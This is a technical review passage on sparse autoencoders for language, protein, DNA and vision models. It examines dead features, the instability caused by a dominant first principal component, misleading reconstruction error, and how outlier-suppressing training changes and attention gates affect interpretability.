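Simon and colleagues compared these predictions with untrained SAEs on 454 layers from 19 models of text, images, proteins and DNA. The rank correlation between γ and the share of dead features (1 would be identical ordering) was 0.82 for features that are never positive and 0.89 for those never in the top k. SAEs on one layer of AlphaFold3 and one layer of the protein model ESM3, both with a γ of about 15, started with about 98% of their features dead, as the formula predicts. The ReLU formula, which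 covers features that are never positive, overestimates the share of dead features in some layers because real activations can have heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a rare extreme input can activate a feature that would otherwise be dead.

γ, like the cosine, doesn't change when the activations rotate. It is the same whether one coordinate averages 1,000 or ten coordinates average 316 each, so the prediction is the same too. A training method that lowered kurtosis only by spreading a constant offset over many coordinates would therefore leave just as many features dead.

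### Why training doesn't repair the damage

An SAE subtracts a learned bias b from its input, so it could in principle learn to subtract μ and revive the dead features. Simon and colleagues found that this happens too slowly when the offset is large. On artificial data with γ of 5 or less, the bias reached about 99% of μ within 200,000 training steps. With γ of 30 or more, it reached only 50–70% of μ after 2 million steps, and 75–90% of the features were still dead.

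The bias is slow to reach μ partly because the live features soon learn to reconstruct μ themselves, which leaves little error to push the bias towards it. The features learn μ quickly because an encoder weight is multiplied by the input, so its gradient grows with the size of the offset, while the gradient of the bias does not. When the researchers froze all the features and trained only the bias, at a γ of 20, it reached 99% of μ in about 120,000 steps. When the features were trained too, it had reached only 87% after a million steps.

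The recovery time also depends on the absolute size of μ, which γ doesn't measure. The AlphaFold3 and ESM3 layers with the same γ had average vectors of length 80,000 and 500, respectively. After the same amount of training, 98% of features were still dead for AlphaFold3, compared with 83% for ESM3.

Starting the bias at μ, which is equivalent to subtracting the average from every activation, removes the fixed shift for every feature. Before any training, this reduced the share of dead features from 83% to almost zero in ESM3 and from 98% to below 5% in AlphaFold3. In ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 features also captured more known biological concepts (100 of 187) than an uncentred one with 8,192 features (73).

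The mean can be a poor choice of centre when a few tokens have very large vectors. In one layer of ModernBERT, a text encoder, 55% of features were dead without centring and 89% were dead after subtracting the mean. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the token vectors, hardly moves when a few tokens are extreme, and subtracting it left no dead features.

Centring can leave many features dead when the remaining variation lies in very few directions. In a middle layer of Evo1, a DNA model, four of 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance, and centring lowered the share of dead features only from 96% to 73%. Rescaling each coordinate separately lowered it to 49%, and whitening, which rescales the principal components to have equal variance, lowered it to zero. The drawback of whitening is that the SAE must then reconstruct low-variance directions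 as accurately as high-variance ones.

For language models, dead features are a weak argument for preventing outliers during training. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead features for every language model they tried, and the worst cases were protein and vision models. Subtracting a centre adds no computation at run time and fixed nearly all of the others. However, the largest language model in their training experiments had only about 400 million parameters, so larger ones could have more dead features.

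### Constant offsets and occasional spikes

A coordinate can also distort an SAE that starts from centred activations if its values are large on some tokens and small on others. For example, vectors might have 768 coordinates, of which 767 have a variance of 1 and the last behaves in one of two ways.

| Last coordinate | Its average | Its variance | γ | PC1's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
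| 1,000 on every token | 1,000 | 0 | 36 | About 0.1% |
| 1,000 on 1% of tokens, 0 on the rest | 10 | 9,900 | 0.1 | 93% |

The first case is an idealised outlier dimension, and the second is an idealised massive activation. Subtracting the average completely removes the outlier dimension but hardly changes the massive activation, and PC1 in the second case points almost exactly along the last coordinate. Real outlier dimensions also vary somewhat between tokens, so they can contribute to both problems.

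*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found this pattern in real models. In models with very large middle-layer activations, one or two principal components accounted for 50–90% of the variance, compared with hundreds in models without such activations.

### The most important features change from run to run

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026), Delisle and Tan examined how a dominant PC1 affects SAEs. They trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B, after subtracting the average. PC1 accounted for between about 70% and 99.9% of the variance in these layers.

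They trained each SAE several times with different random seeds and checked which features recurred. They counted a feature in one run as recurring if the other run had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. They also ranked features by importance, measured by how much the language model's loss rose when they set a feature to zero in the SAE's reconstruction.

In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features failed to recur in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. In the five most affected models, the average for the top 50 was between 43.5 and 48. One would expect the most important features to be the most reproducible, since the model and its data should determine them most firmly.

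Delisle and Tan attribute this to PC1 having no unique sparse decomposition. Write v for the direction of PC1, and suppose an activation is 100v. An SAE can represent it with one feature pointing along v. It can also use two features that each lean 60 degrees away from v, in opposite directions along some perpendicular direction u:

d₁ = 0.5v + 0.87u and d₂ = 0.5v − 0.87u

100d₁ + 100d₂ = 100v

The parts along u cancel, so this reconstruction is also exact. Another run can use a different perpendicular direction u′. Its features then have a cosine of only 0.25 with the first run's, so none match. Infinitely many choices of angle and direction satisfy TopK equally well, as long as the number of active features stays within its limit.

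Delisle and Tan found between 38 and 106 features of this kind in each SAE, about 1% of the active features. At most 2.6% of them recurred in another run. Only half of the models had a feature that pointed almost exactly along PC1, but in those models it recurred in every run.

The same example shows why these features look important. Setting d₁ to zero leaves 100d₂, which is 50v − 87u. This halves the PC1 component and adds a large component along u that the model never produced. To test which change raises the loss, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each important feature's contribution that lay outside PC1. This kept the reconstruction of PC1 intact, yet in four models it reproduced 88–100% of the increase in loss caused by removing the whole feature. The importance ranking therefore largely reflects how one SAE divided up PC1, and is a poor guide to the concepts that the language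 model uses.

Setting a feature to zero is a harsh test, and the effect is weaker in some models under milder tests. Delisle and Tan also replaced a feature's value with another of its own positive values, only where the feature was active. By this measure, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features recurred without any repair, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's did, so the choice of test can't explain the whole problem.

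The SAE's training objective also affects recurrence. In the example, the slanted pair needs two activations of 100 to represent what a single aligned feature could represent with one activation of 100, so a penalty on the sum of the activations should favour the aligned feature. Adding this penalty to GPT-2's SAE raised recurrence among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active features and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. An older type of SAE, which uses such a penalty instead of TopK, had a recurrence rate of at least 95% in every model tested.

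The penalty evidently makes the solution more reproducible, but it didn't work quite as the argument suggests, because it didn't reduce PC1 to a single feature. With the penalty, different runs learned mostly the same features partly aligned with PC1. But the number of these features rose from 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up 73% of the top 50.

### Why a low error can be misleading

Researchers usually judge an SAE by the share of variance it fails to reconstruct. PC1 distorts this number in a way that a short calculation makes precise. Write w₁ for the share of variance along PC1. Errors along PC1 and errors perpendicular to it add up as squares, so

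total error = w₁ · (error on PC1) + (1 − w₁) · (content error)

Each error is a share of the variance in its own part, so the content error is the share of the variance outside PC1 that the SAE misses. SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, because mistakes there are so costly. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, it accounted for less than 0.3% of the total reconstruction error. Dropping the first term gives

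content error ≈ total error / (1 − w₁)

In GPT-2, PC1's share of the variance (w₁) is 0.9685 and the SAE's total error is 0.004428. Dividing the total error by 1 − w₁, or 0.0315, gives 0.1406, which matches the measured content error of 0.14056. An SAE that appears to explain 99.6% of the variance therefore misses 14% of the variance outside PC1. In Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 0.99888, the total error is 0.04%, and the content error is 33%, about 890 times as large as the total error.

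The content error is the more useful number only if PC1 carries little information about the text, which seems to be the case. Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers to recognise sentiment, news topics and emotions from the activations. Given only PC1, the classifiers were right 38–40% of the time, little better than guessing. Those given everything except PC1 did as well as those given the full activations.

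The language model still depends on PC1. Replacing PC1's value with its overall average raised GPT-2's loss from 3.93 to 4.73 and Qwen-2.5-7B's from 2.58 to 8.44. When Delisle and Tan instead used the average for each token position, GPT-2's loss stayed at 3.93, so its PC1 is close to a fixed signal that marks the first token. Qwen-2.5-7B's loss still rose to 4.44, so its PC1 isn't just a function of position.

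Since rotation doesn't change w₁, a kurtosis near 3 says nothing about how far an SAE's total error understates its content error.

### Removing PC1 before training the SAE

Delisle and Tan's main repair takes PC1 out of the SAE's task. With μ as the average activation and v as the direction of PC1, it has three steps:

1. Compute the PC1 part of each activation, p = (v·(x − μ))v.
2. Train the SAE to reconstruct the rest, x − μ − p.
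3. Add μ and p back to the SAE's output before passing it to the language model.

The language model still receives the signal it depends on, but the SAE no longer has to represent it. In the models where important features had been unusually unstable, recurrence among the top 50 features rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

Reconstruction also improved, far more in Qwen-2.5-7B than in the other models. The content error fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 33.0% to 21.8%, and by 0.8–4.9% in the others. The damage from replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction fell by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by at most 11% in the others.

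The gain probably comes from freeing up features. On tokens with massive activations, the ordinary SAEs for three of the models used about 63 of their 64 active features for directions partly aligned with PC1, leaving almost none for the rest of the vector. The repair also increased the number of features in regular use. In Qwen-2.5-7B, 5,098 of 14,336 features activated on at least about one token in a thousand before the repair, and 7,638 did afterwards. So a dominant PC1 can leave much of a dictionary idle even when the activations are centred, although "idle" here includes rarely active features, which Simon and colleagues don't count as dead.

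SAEs that are already trained can also be repaired more simply, by leaving every feature with a squared cosine of at least 0.01 to PC1 out of the ranking. This excludes 0.7–3.9% of the active features. Of the 50 most important features that remain, 77.5–96% recur. In GPT-2, these 50 raise the loss by an average of only 0.013 each, compared with 0.097 for the original top 50. The SAE doesn't change, so its content error stays the same.

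### Whitening, normalising and filtering

Delisle and Tan compared removing PC1 with several other ways of preparing the activations. The table gives the content error and the language model's loss when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction, averaged over three runs. Each SAE has up to 64 active features, or up to 63 plus the PC1 value when PC1 is removed.

| Preparation | GPT-2: content error | Loss | Qwen-2.5-7B: content error | Loss |
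|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average only | 13.7% | 4.114 | 32.3% | 2.505 |
| Also remove PC1 | 13.4% | 4.116 | 20.2% | 2.465 |
| Whiten | 13.4% | 4.136 | 19.6% | 2.465 |
| Normalise each token | 13.8% | 4.129 | 47.4% | 2.656 |
| Train without the largest tokens | 7,687% | 5.320 | 25,329% | 2.866 |

Whitening reduced the content error about as much as removing PC1 did, but it more than doubled the total error in Qwen-2.5-7B. None of the methods lowered the loss in GPT-2 at this fixed budget, so for models like it, they mainly help in choosing reproducible features.

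The huge errors in the last row occur because these SAEs were trained without massive activations and fail badly on them. On the remaining tokens, filtering worked about as well as removing PC1 in GPT-2 but worse than the standard method in Qwen-2.5-7B. Qwen Scope, a public set of SAEs for Qwen models, was trained on data filtered this way. On all tokens, the content error of these SAEs was typically about 99 times the total error. When Delisle and Tan left out the 0.8% of tokens with the largest vectors, the two errors became nearly equal in the early and middle layers they tested. Anyone who uses an SAE trained on filtered data therefore has to filter the text they analyse too.

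Excluding just the first token is enough to lower PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share falls only from 99.9% to 99.7%. In GPT-2, ignoring the first token when measuring importance raised recurrence among the top 50 from 5.5% to 70%, without retraining the SAE.

### Are the repaired features easier to understand?

Delisle and Tan also tested interpretability, since features that recur aren't necessarily easier to interpret. In one test, a language model described each feature based on texts that activate it, and a second model used the description to predict whether the feature would activate on new text. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the 100 most important features in Pythia-1.4B, removing PC1 raised the score from 0.55 to 0.73, and from 0.67 to 0.74 when the two models swapped roles.

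Scores for the most important features also rose in GPT-2, two other Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, but fell in Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3.1-8B, where they went from 0.84 to 0.74. Scores for randomly chosen features barely changed in most models. This suggests that the repair mainly replaces uninterpretable features at the top of the ranking with ordinary ones, and doesn't make ordinary features easier to interpret.

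Classification results were similar. When classifiers used the 20 most informative features to recognise sentiment, topic or emotion, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model. This makes sense if PC1 carries little content, because a classifier can ignore the features that represent it.

The repair helped more with changing a model's behaviour. Delisle and Tan picked five features from the top 50 and edited their values to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are". With the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. Removing PC1 raised the success rate to 7%, 38% and 2%, respectively, and filtering the ranking, which needs less compute, did about as well. In Pythia-160M, no ranking worked.

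Removing PC1 made little difference to reproducibility across the whole dictionary. Between 44% and 68% of all features recurred in another run whether or not PC1 was removed, and in GPT-2 removing it lowered the share slightly, from 46.6% to 44.3%. The dominant direction therefore explains why the top of the ranking is so unstable, but a third to a half of an SAE's features depend on the random seed for some other reason.

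## Are models trained without outliers easier to decompose?

A brief literature search in December 2026 found no study that trained SAEs on two language models that differed only in whether training prevented outliers. The closest evidence, from ordinary language models and one vision model, suggests that shrinking the dominant direction would make an SAE's reported error more accurate and its most important features more reproducible, but might not make the rest of the activations easier to reconstruct. Low kurtosis alone doesn't guarantee either benefit.

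### Two meanings of "uniform"

Activations can be uniform in two senses: no coordinate stands out, which kurtosis measures, or no direction dominates. In the second case, the average vector is short compared with the variation around it (γ is small), and PC1 accounts for little of the variance.

The table compares these measures for idealised vectors with 768 coordinates, where 767 have a variance of 1 and the last has a large component.

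| Large component | Kurtosis, averaged over tokens | γ | PC1's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 on every token | 765 | 36 | 0.1% |
| The same, randomly rotated | 3 | 36 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 on 1% of tokens, 0 on the rest | 11 | 0.1 | 93% |
| The same, randomly rotated | 3 | 0.1 | 93% |

Rotation changes only the kurtosis column, but an SAE's problems depend on the other two. Kurtosis can be misleading even without a rotation. In the third row, it is 765 on the affected tokens and about 3 on the others, so the average is only 11 even though PC1 holds 93% of the variance.

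Axis-aligned outliers and dead features are also separate in real models. GPT-2 has outlier dimensions, yet Simon and colleagues found that it had a γ below 1 and almost no dead features. In the protein model ESM3, the share of dead features fell from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones, with the same SAE settings throughout. When Simon and colleagues varied only γ in artificial activations, dead features increased with γ every time.

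### Did OrthoAdam shrink the large component or only spread it?

Kaul and colleagues explain OrthoAdam by analogy with rotating a vector so that its largest coordinate shrinks but its length stays the same. If the only effect of training with OrthoAdam were such a rotation, it would not improve SAEs.

They also plot the largest coordinate divided by the vector's length at each layer. Like kurtosis, this ratio depends on the axes, so it can't distinguish between the two possibilities. Its correlation with kurtosis was at least 0.85 in all but one of the cases they report.

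Their published figures do put rough limits on vector lengths. A vector is at least as long as its largest coordinate, M. If its d coordinates average about zero and have kurtosis κ, there is also an upper limit:

length ≤ M · √(d/κ)

This holds because kurtosis is d · Σx⁴ / (Σx²)², and Σx⁴ can't exceed M² · Σx². The table gives both limits for the GPT-2-style models. The upper limits are approximate because Kaul and colleagues averaged M and κ separately across layers.

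| Model | Change | Length at the first token | Length at other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130M | None | 7,000–8,600 | 1,000–2,400 |
| | Softmax-1 | 1,100–2,400 | 970–2,200 |
| | OrthoAdam | 4,300–5,600 | 430–2,700 |
| | Both | 320–2,800 | 260–2,700 |
| 1.4B | None | 57,000–63,000 | 7,100–17,000 |
| | Both | 180–4,700 | 130–3,500 |

At 130 million parameters, softmax-1 alone cut the first token's vector to about a third of its length or less, close to the length of the other tokens' vectors. OrthoAdam alone shortened it by between a fifth and a half. At the other tokens, where OrthoAdam lowered kurtosis most, the ranges of vector lengths with and without it overlap almost completely, so the large component there may only have spread across more dimensions. At 1.4 billion parameters, the two changes together cut the first token's vector to a twelfth of its length or less, so they did more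 than rotate it.

In the public GPT-2 model, PC1 dominates almost entirely because of the first token. If that also holds for these GPT-2-style models, softmax-1 probably helps an SAE more than OrthoAdam does, even though OrthoAdam lowers kurtosis more. Kaul and colleagues did not report PC1's share of the variance, so this is an inference.

In the shorter runs with softmax-1 and single-scale normalisation, the largest activation was 432 with Adam and 17.8 with SGD plus momentum. By the same calculation, the SGD model's kurtosis of 5.0 limits its vectors to a length of about 220, roughly half the minimum for Adam. SGD therefore seems to produce shorter vectors as well as making them align less with the coordinate axes, although the SGD run was eight times as long as the Adam run.

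### Gates, learned sinks and the other changes

Models with gates are still trained with Adam, so their large components should still line up with coordinate axes. If a gate lowers the largest activation, the component has probably shrunk rather than rotated away from an axis.

How much this would reduce PC1's share depends on which study's measurements are used. The estimates here assume that a massive activation occurs on 1% of tokens in a model with 2,048 coordinates, and that the other coordinates have a variance of 1. In the first Qwen study, the best gate lowered the largest activation from 1,053 to 94, which would cut PC1's share from 84% to 4%. In the later Qwen study, the peak fell from 6,000 to 2,800, which would barely change PC1's share, from 99.4% to 97.4%. Outlier dimensions may account for some of those remaining peaks, and subtracting the average would remove the constant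 part of those dimensions.

Learned sinks look less promising. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* reports that gpt-oss-20b still has first-token sinks, particularly in the middle layers. The sinks rise and fall from layer to layer, possibly because layers with a short attention window alternate with layers that attend to the whole text. If massive activations also persist in this model, as the paper hypothesises, a few directions would still dominate the token vectors, and SAEs on gpt-oss would have much the same PC1 problem as SAEs on ordinary models.

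A large component can more easily go undetected when the training change is to the optimiser. Park and colleagues' best Muon model kept its attention sinks even though its excess kurtosis was near zero. This would be expected if a large component had moved away from the axes, although a sink can also exist without one. SOAP could hide a large component in the same way.

GatedNorm and the *TWEO* penalty both keep an Adam-type optimiser, so they probably shrink large components in absolute terms. But PC1's share is relative, so it would stay the same if the whole residual stream shrank.

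### Comparing ordinary models

Across ten ordinary language models, Delisle and Tan found that the more variance PC1 accounts for, the fewer of the 50 most important features recur in another SAE run (correlation −0.93). The table omits one of the ten, Llama-3.1-70B, in which 38% of the top 50 features recurred.

| Model | PC1's share | Top 50 recurring | All features recurring | Content error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
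| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 92% | 58% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 87% | 58% | 20.8% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 47.5% | 47% | 11.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 13% | 49% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 4% | 62% | 28.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 6% | 63% | 22.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 39.5% | 66% | 25.5% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 5.5% | 47% | 14.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% | 48% | 33.0% |

The correlation depends heavily on the top three models. Among the six models with a PC1 share above 93%, it is only about −0.06. The rank correlation for all ten models is also weaker, at −0.73. Two of the top three are Gemma models, so something else about Gemma could explain part of the pattern.

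PC1's share depends on the input as well as the model. For Gemma-2-2B, it is 77% when texts begin with the usual start token and 9% when they don't. Models also differ in their data, tokenisers, width and normalisation, any of which could affect both PC1 and the SAE's features. A comparison across models therefore can't show that reducing PC1's share would make features more reproducible.

The other two measures don't rise or fall consistently with PC1's share. Recurrence across the whole dictionary ranges from 47% to 66%, in no clear order. Content error depends more on width. It is lowest in Pythia-70M, which has 512 coordinates, and above 20% in every model with 2,048 or more. All these SAEs use the same number of active features, so it makes sense that they miss more in wider models.

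Qwen-2.5-7B is the one case where a dominant PC1 seems to have raised the content error a lot. It has the same width as Gemma-2-9B (3,584), but its content error is 33.0%, compared with Gemma's 21.7%. When Delisle and Tan removed PC1 before training the SAEs, the errors became almost equal, at 21.8% and 21.5%. This is only one pair of models, but the result fits the idea that PC1 had been using up the SAE's capacity.

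### Comparing layers of one model

Comparing layers within one model avoids most differences between models, since the data and tokeniser are the same. Delisle and Tan did this with Pythia-1.4B, using a separate set of SAEs.

| Layer | PC1's share | Top 50 recurring | All features recurring | Loss with the SAE inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93.8% | 14% | 30% | 3.25 |
| 12 | 93.0% | 8% | 63% | 3.23 |
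| 23 (last) | 11.1% | 96% | 65% | 3.67 |

The important features are highly reproducible at the last layer, where PC1 is small, and removing PC1 there doesn't improve them. But the SAE at the last layer also damages the model's predictions most, so reproducible features evidently don't guarantee an accurate SAE.

Comparisons between layers have their own confounds. The last layer's features may be more reproducible because that layer prepares the output, and an SAE's errors there affect the predictions almost directly. PC1's share is nearly the same at layers 3 and 12, yet twice as many features recur at layer 12.

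Delisle and Tan also measured how much of the variance lies along the dominant direction (PC1) at each layer of Pythia-160M. In untrained copies, the share is 4–5% at every layer. In the trained model, it grows from 5% in the embeddings to 59% at layer 2 and 93% at layer 3. It is still 64% at the last layer, but falls to 6% after the final normalisation, which gives all the vectors similar lengths.

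In a middle layer of Pythia-1.4B, the length of a token's vector and its value along the first principal component (PC1) have a correlation above 0.999. PC1's dominance in Pythia therefore seems to consist largely of differences in vector length. This makes length a useful clue to PC1's dominance in models like Kaul and colleagues', for which nobody has published PC1's share of the variance.

### Changing PC1 while keeping everything else fixed

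Experiments that change only PC1 are better evidence of cause. Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from the activations of Pythia-160M, and recurrence among the top 50 rose from 4% to 86%. When they removed between 2 and 50 of the leading principal components, recurrence was 74–90%, so almost all the benefit came from removing PC1.

They also used crosscoders, a variant of the SAE that reconstructs two sets of activations from one shared set of features. When both sets came from Pythia-1.4B, removing PC1 raised recurrence among the top 50 from 3–4% to 83–93%. Removing a random direction instead gave 1–3%.

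In one crosscoder experiment, both inputs were copies of the same activations, except that the deviation along PC1 was doubled in the second copy.

| Inputs | Content error | Content error with PC1 removed | All features recurring | All recurring with PC1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies | 36.6% | 27.5% | 67% | 67% |
| PC1 doubled in one copy | 44.5% | 30.5% | 60% | 67% |

A larger PC1 therefore made the rest of the activations harder to reconstruct. Part of the increase probably comes from how the method rescales its inputs, because the error also rose by 3 points with PC1 removed.

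These results suggest that if a training change only shrank PC1, SAEs should improve about as much as they do when an analyst removes PC1 from an ordinary model. The important features would become reproducible, but the content error would fall by less than 5% in most models. A real training change will also alter other things, so it could help more than this or do harm.

### Registers in a vision model

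The closest thing to a direct test comes from DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns from unlabelled images. It tends to store intermediate results in a few background patches, whose vectors are extremely long. Registers are extra tokens where the model can store these results instead. Developers can include registers during training, or add one to a trained model and move the neuron activations that produce the long vectors to it.

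Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the image patches and left out the registers. The table gives averages over three SAE runs.

| Version of DINOv2 | PC1's share | Longest vector ÷ median | Total error | Content error | Features recurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 57 | 1.3% | 34.3% | 29% |
| Ordinary, PC1 removed for the SAE | 96.2% | 57 | 1.3% | 33.3% | 17% |
| Register added later, 2 neurons | 75.7% | 19 | 8.5% | 34.9% | 25% |
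| Register added later, 50 neurons | 4.0% | 2.3 | 41.5% | 42.9% | 14% |
| Trained with registers | 4.0% | 1.7 | 42.8% | 44.1% | 16% |

Training with registers reduced PC1's share from 96.2% to 4.0%, and the total error became almost equal to the content error. The reported error of an SAE trained on such a model is therefore a realistic measure of what the SAE misses.

But the SAE's content error rose from 34.3% to 44.1%, and the share of its features that recurred in another run fell from 29% to 16%. Differences between training runs can't be the main reason, because adding a register to the ordinary model after training, without changing its weights, gave nearly the same results.

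One possible explanation is that the extreme patches resemble each other in more than their PC1 component. An SAE could then reconstruct them easily, which would lower the average error. Removing them would leave only the variance that is harder to reconstruct, so the average error would rise even though the ordinary patches are no more difficult than before.

The fall in recurrence is also ambiguous. Removing PC1 from the ordinary model lowered recurrence almost as much, so many of the recurring features probably represented PC1. With registers, the median cosine similarity between a feature and its best match in another run rose from 0.40 to 0.48, but fewer matches passed the threshold of 0.7.

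This experiment was small, with 512 training images and one layer, and Delisle and Tan did not rank the vision features by importance. Language models may also behave differently. In GPT-2, the content error is about 13.6% whether or not it includes the tokens with extreme vectors.

### Public SAEs on gated models

Some suitable SAEs already exist. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares five public SAE collections for Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. Raschka lists Qwen3.5 as using gated attention. The comparison includes no SAEs for gpt-oss, Qwen3-Next or any of the experimental models trained to avoid outliers.

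The Qwen3.5 SAEs come from *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers three Qwen3 models and four Qwen3.5 models. Three pairs across the two families match closely in size. For example, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B both have 4,096 coordinates, and both have SAEs with 64K features, in versions with 50 or 100 active features. If the smaller Qwen3.5 models have the same gates, researchers could use these pairs to compare gated and ungated models without training anything.

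Delisle and Tan measured the ungated half of that pair. On all tokens, PC1 accounts for 99.7% of the variance at layer 7 of Qwen3-8B and 99.1% at layer 18. Without the 0.8% of tokens with the longest vectors, the shares fell to 2.9% and 2.5%. Their texts were at most 128 tokens long, so 0.8% is about one token per text, presumably the first. Massive activations therefore account for almost all of PC1's large share, and outlier dimensions, if Qwen3-8B has them as Qwen3-235B does, contribute little.

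These figures also give some idea of how easy a Qwen model without massive activations might be to decompose. On the remaining tokens, SAEs with 50 active features still missed 25% of the content variance at layer 7 and 34% at layer 18.

Repeating the measurements on Qwen3.5-9B would show whether PC1 is still dominant there. A comparison of the SAEs would be harder to interpret, because the two generations differ in their training data and probably in how many layers use softmax attention. The filtering of *Qwen-Scope*'s training data also removes much of the difference that the comparison is meant to test.

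### An experiment that would decide

A decisive test needs pairs of models trained on the same data, with the same size and starting weights, and several training runs of each. Models with about 130 million parameters would be large enough to start with, because Kaul and colleagues' shorter runs at that size already showed clear differences in kurtosis.

Both models in each pair should be trained with the same optimiser, because the optimiser affects more than outliers. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) reports that Muon, Adam and SGD produce features of systematically different quality when the architecture and training budget are equal. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) finds that the optimiser changes the relative strength of the features a model learns from the same data. In its theoretical model, gradient descent learns the largest component first,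 while a simplified Muon learns all of them at once. If a Muon model had clearer features than an Adam model, it would be unclear whether the missing outliers were the reason.

Published experiments suggest three sets of models that would avoid this problem:

- **OrthoAdam with softmax-1.** One model would have single-scale normalisation, which kept kurtosis low, and the other would have one scale per coordinate, which didn't.
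- **Muon with Adam for the embeddings.** One model would be the standard version, and the other would add single-scale normalisation and embedding projections.
- **Adam with different attention.** Sun, Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary GPT-2, one with a learned sink token before every text, and one whose attention had an extra learned key and value. Most of the attention in the last model went to the extra key and value. A gated version would complete the set.

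Researchers would first measure PC1's share and γ in every model, with and without the first token. They would then train several SAEs per model and compare content error and how often features recur, both for important features and for all features. They would also compare how well descriptions predict a feature's activity and how well editing features changes behaviour.

The two most important controls are a randomly rotated copy of the ordinary model and the ordinary model with PC1 removed before SAE training. The rotated copy has low kurtosis but the same large component. If SAEs did better on it than on the original, alignment with the axes would matter by itself, perhaps because the SAE is also trained with Adam. Changing how the model is trained would be justified only if SAEs did better on a model trained without outliers than on the second control.

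## Do the changes make other parts of the model harder to read?

Some of the changes make other parts of the model harder to read. A gate with a separate value for each element prevents researchers from reading a component's effect from its weights alone, whether the gate acts on attention heads or follows a normalisation layer. Softmax-1, learned sinks and new optimisers don't cause this problem. These conclusions are derived from the formulas and have experimental support only where a measurement is mentioned.

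### Reading an attention head from its weights

Circuit analysis explains a model's behaviour by tracing what information its components pass to one another. The standard treatment of attention comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Suppose we already know the attention weights aᵢⱼ of the current token i on the tokens j up to and including it. The value matrix W_V turns each token's vector xⱼ into a value vector, and the output matrix W_O writes the weighted sum to the residual stream:

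output at token i = W_O Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) xⱼ

The product W_O W_V is a single fixed matrix. It determines what an attention head copies, and the attention weights determine which tokens the head copies from, so researchers can study the two separately.

In a model whose only layer is an attention layer, multiplying this matrix by the embedding table on one side and the output table on the other shows how attending to any word changes the score of every next word. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the result has 2.5 billion entries. The attention weight depends on both the current word and the earlier word it attends to, but for a given weight, the effect on the next-word scores depends only on the earlier word.

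In deeper models, multiplying one component's output matrix by a later component's input matrix shows how strongly the two are connected. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues describe heads that mostly attend to the current token and whose merged matrix has large negative eigenvalues. Such a head subtracts much of what it reads, so it may be removing old information from the residual stream.

### What a gate does to the merged matrix

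A gate on the head's output inserts a diagonal matrix Dᵢ, which holds the gate values for the current token:

output at token i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (W_O Dᵢ W_V) xⱼ

A per-head gate multiplies a head's output by a single number gᵢ, which can be absorbed into the attention weights. The weights become gᵢaᵢⱼ and the merged matrix W_O W_V stays the same, so researchers have one more number to explain for each head and token. With a per-element gate, the merged matrix becomes W_O Dᵢ W_V, where Dᵢ is the diagonal matrix of gate values, and it changes with the current token.

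For example, suppose an attention head works on vectors with two elements, and its value and output matrices both leave vectors unchanged. The head puts all its attention on a token with the vector (1, 1).

| Gate at the current token | Head's output |
|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) |
| Per head: 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Per head: 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1) |
| Per element: 0.9 and 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1) |
| Per element: 0.1 and 0.9 | (0.1, 0.9) |

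The last two outputs are 77 degrees apart, although the head read the same token both times. In an extreme case, both elements read the same feature and write it with opposite signs. With gate values of 0.9 and 0.1, the head then adds 0.8 of the feature, and with 0.1 and 0.9 it subtracts 0.8. W_O W_V is zero in both cases, so someone who ignored the gate would conclude that the head does nothing.

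A per-element gate could help a model predict text. Suppose a head attends to "take" both in "take this into" and in "take this for". Without a gate, it must raise the scores of "account" and "granted" in the same proportion in both cases. With a per-element gate, it can raise the score of "account" more after "into" and that of "granted" more after "for". But the head's effect on the next word then depends on the current word as well as the attended word, so a full table of these effects for the one-layer model would need 125 trillion entries instead of 2.5 billion.

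A gate on the values is easier to handle because its matrix Dⱼ depends on the token that receives the attention. The effect on the next word therefore still depends only on that token. The smaller table can still be made for a one-layer model, but a single matrix product is no longer enough to compute it.

### Does better performance require the harder version?

Qiu, Wang and colleagues credit part of the gate's benefit to the nonlinearity it adds between W_V and W_O. That nonlinearity can also prevent the two from being merged into one fixed matrix, but most of the measured gain is possible with a fixed merged matrix. In their 15-billion-parameter models, the per-head gate, which keeps the merged matrix fixed, achieved 88% of the per-element gate's reduction in perplexity. Applying RMSNorm to each head's output achieved 68%. RMSNorm also keeps the merged matrix fixed, because it divides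 the output by one number and its learned scales can be merged into W_O.

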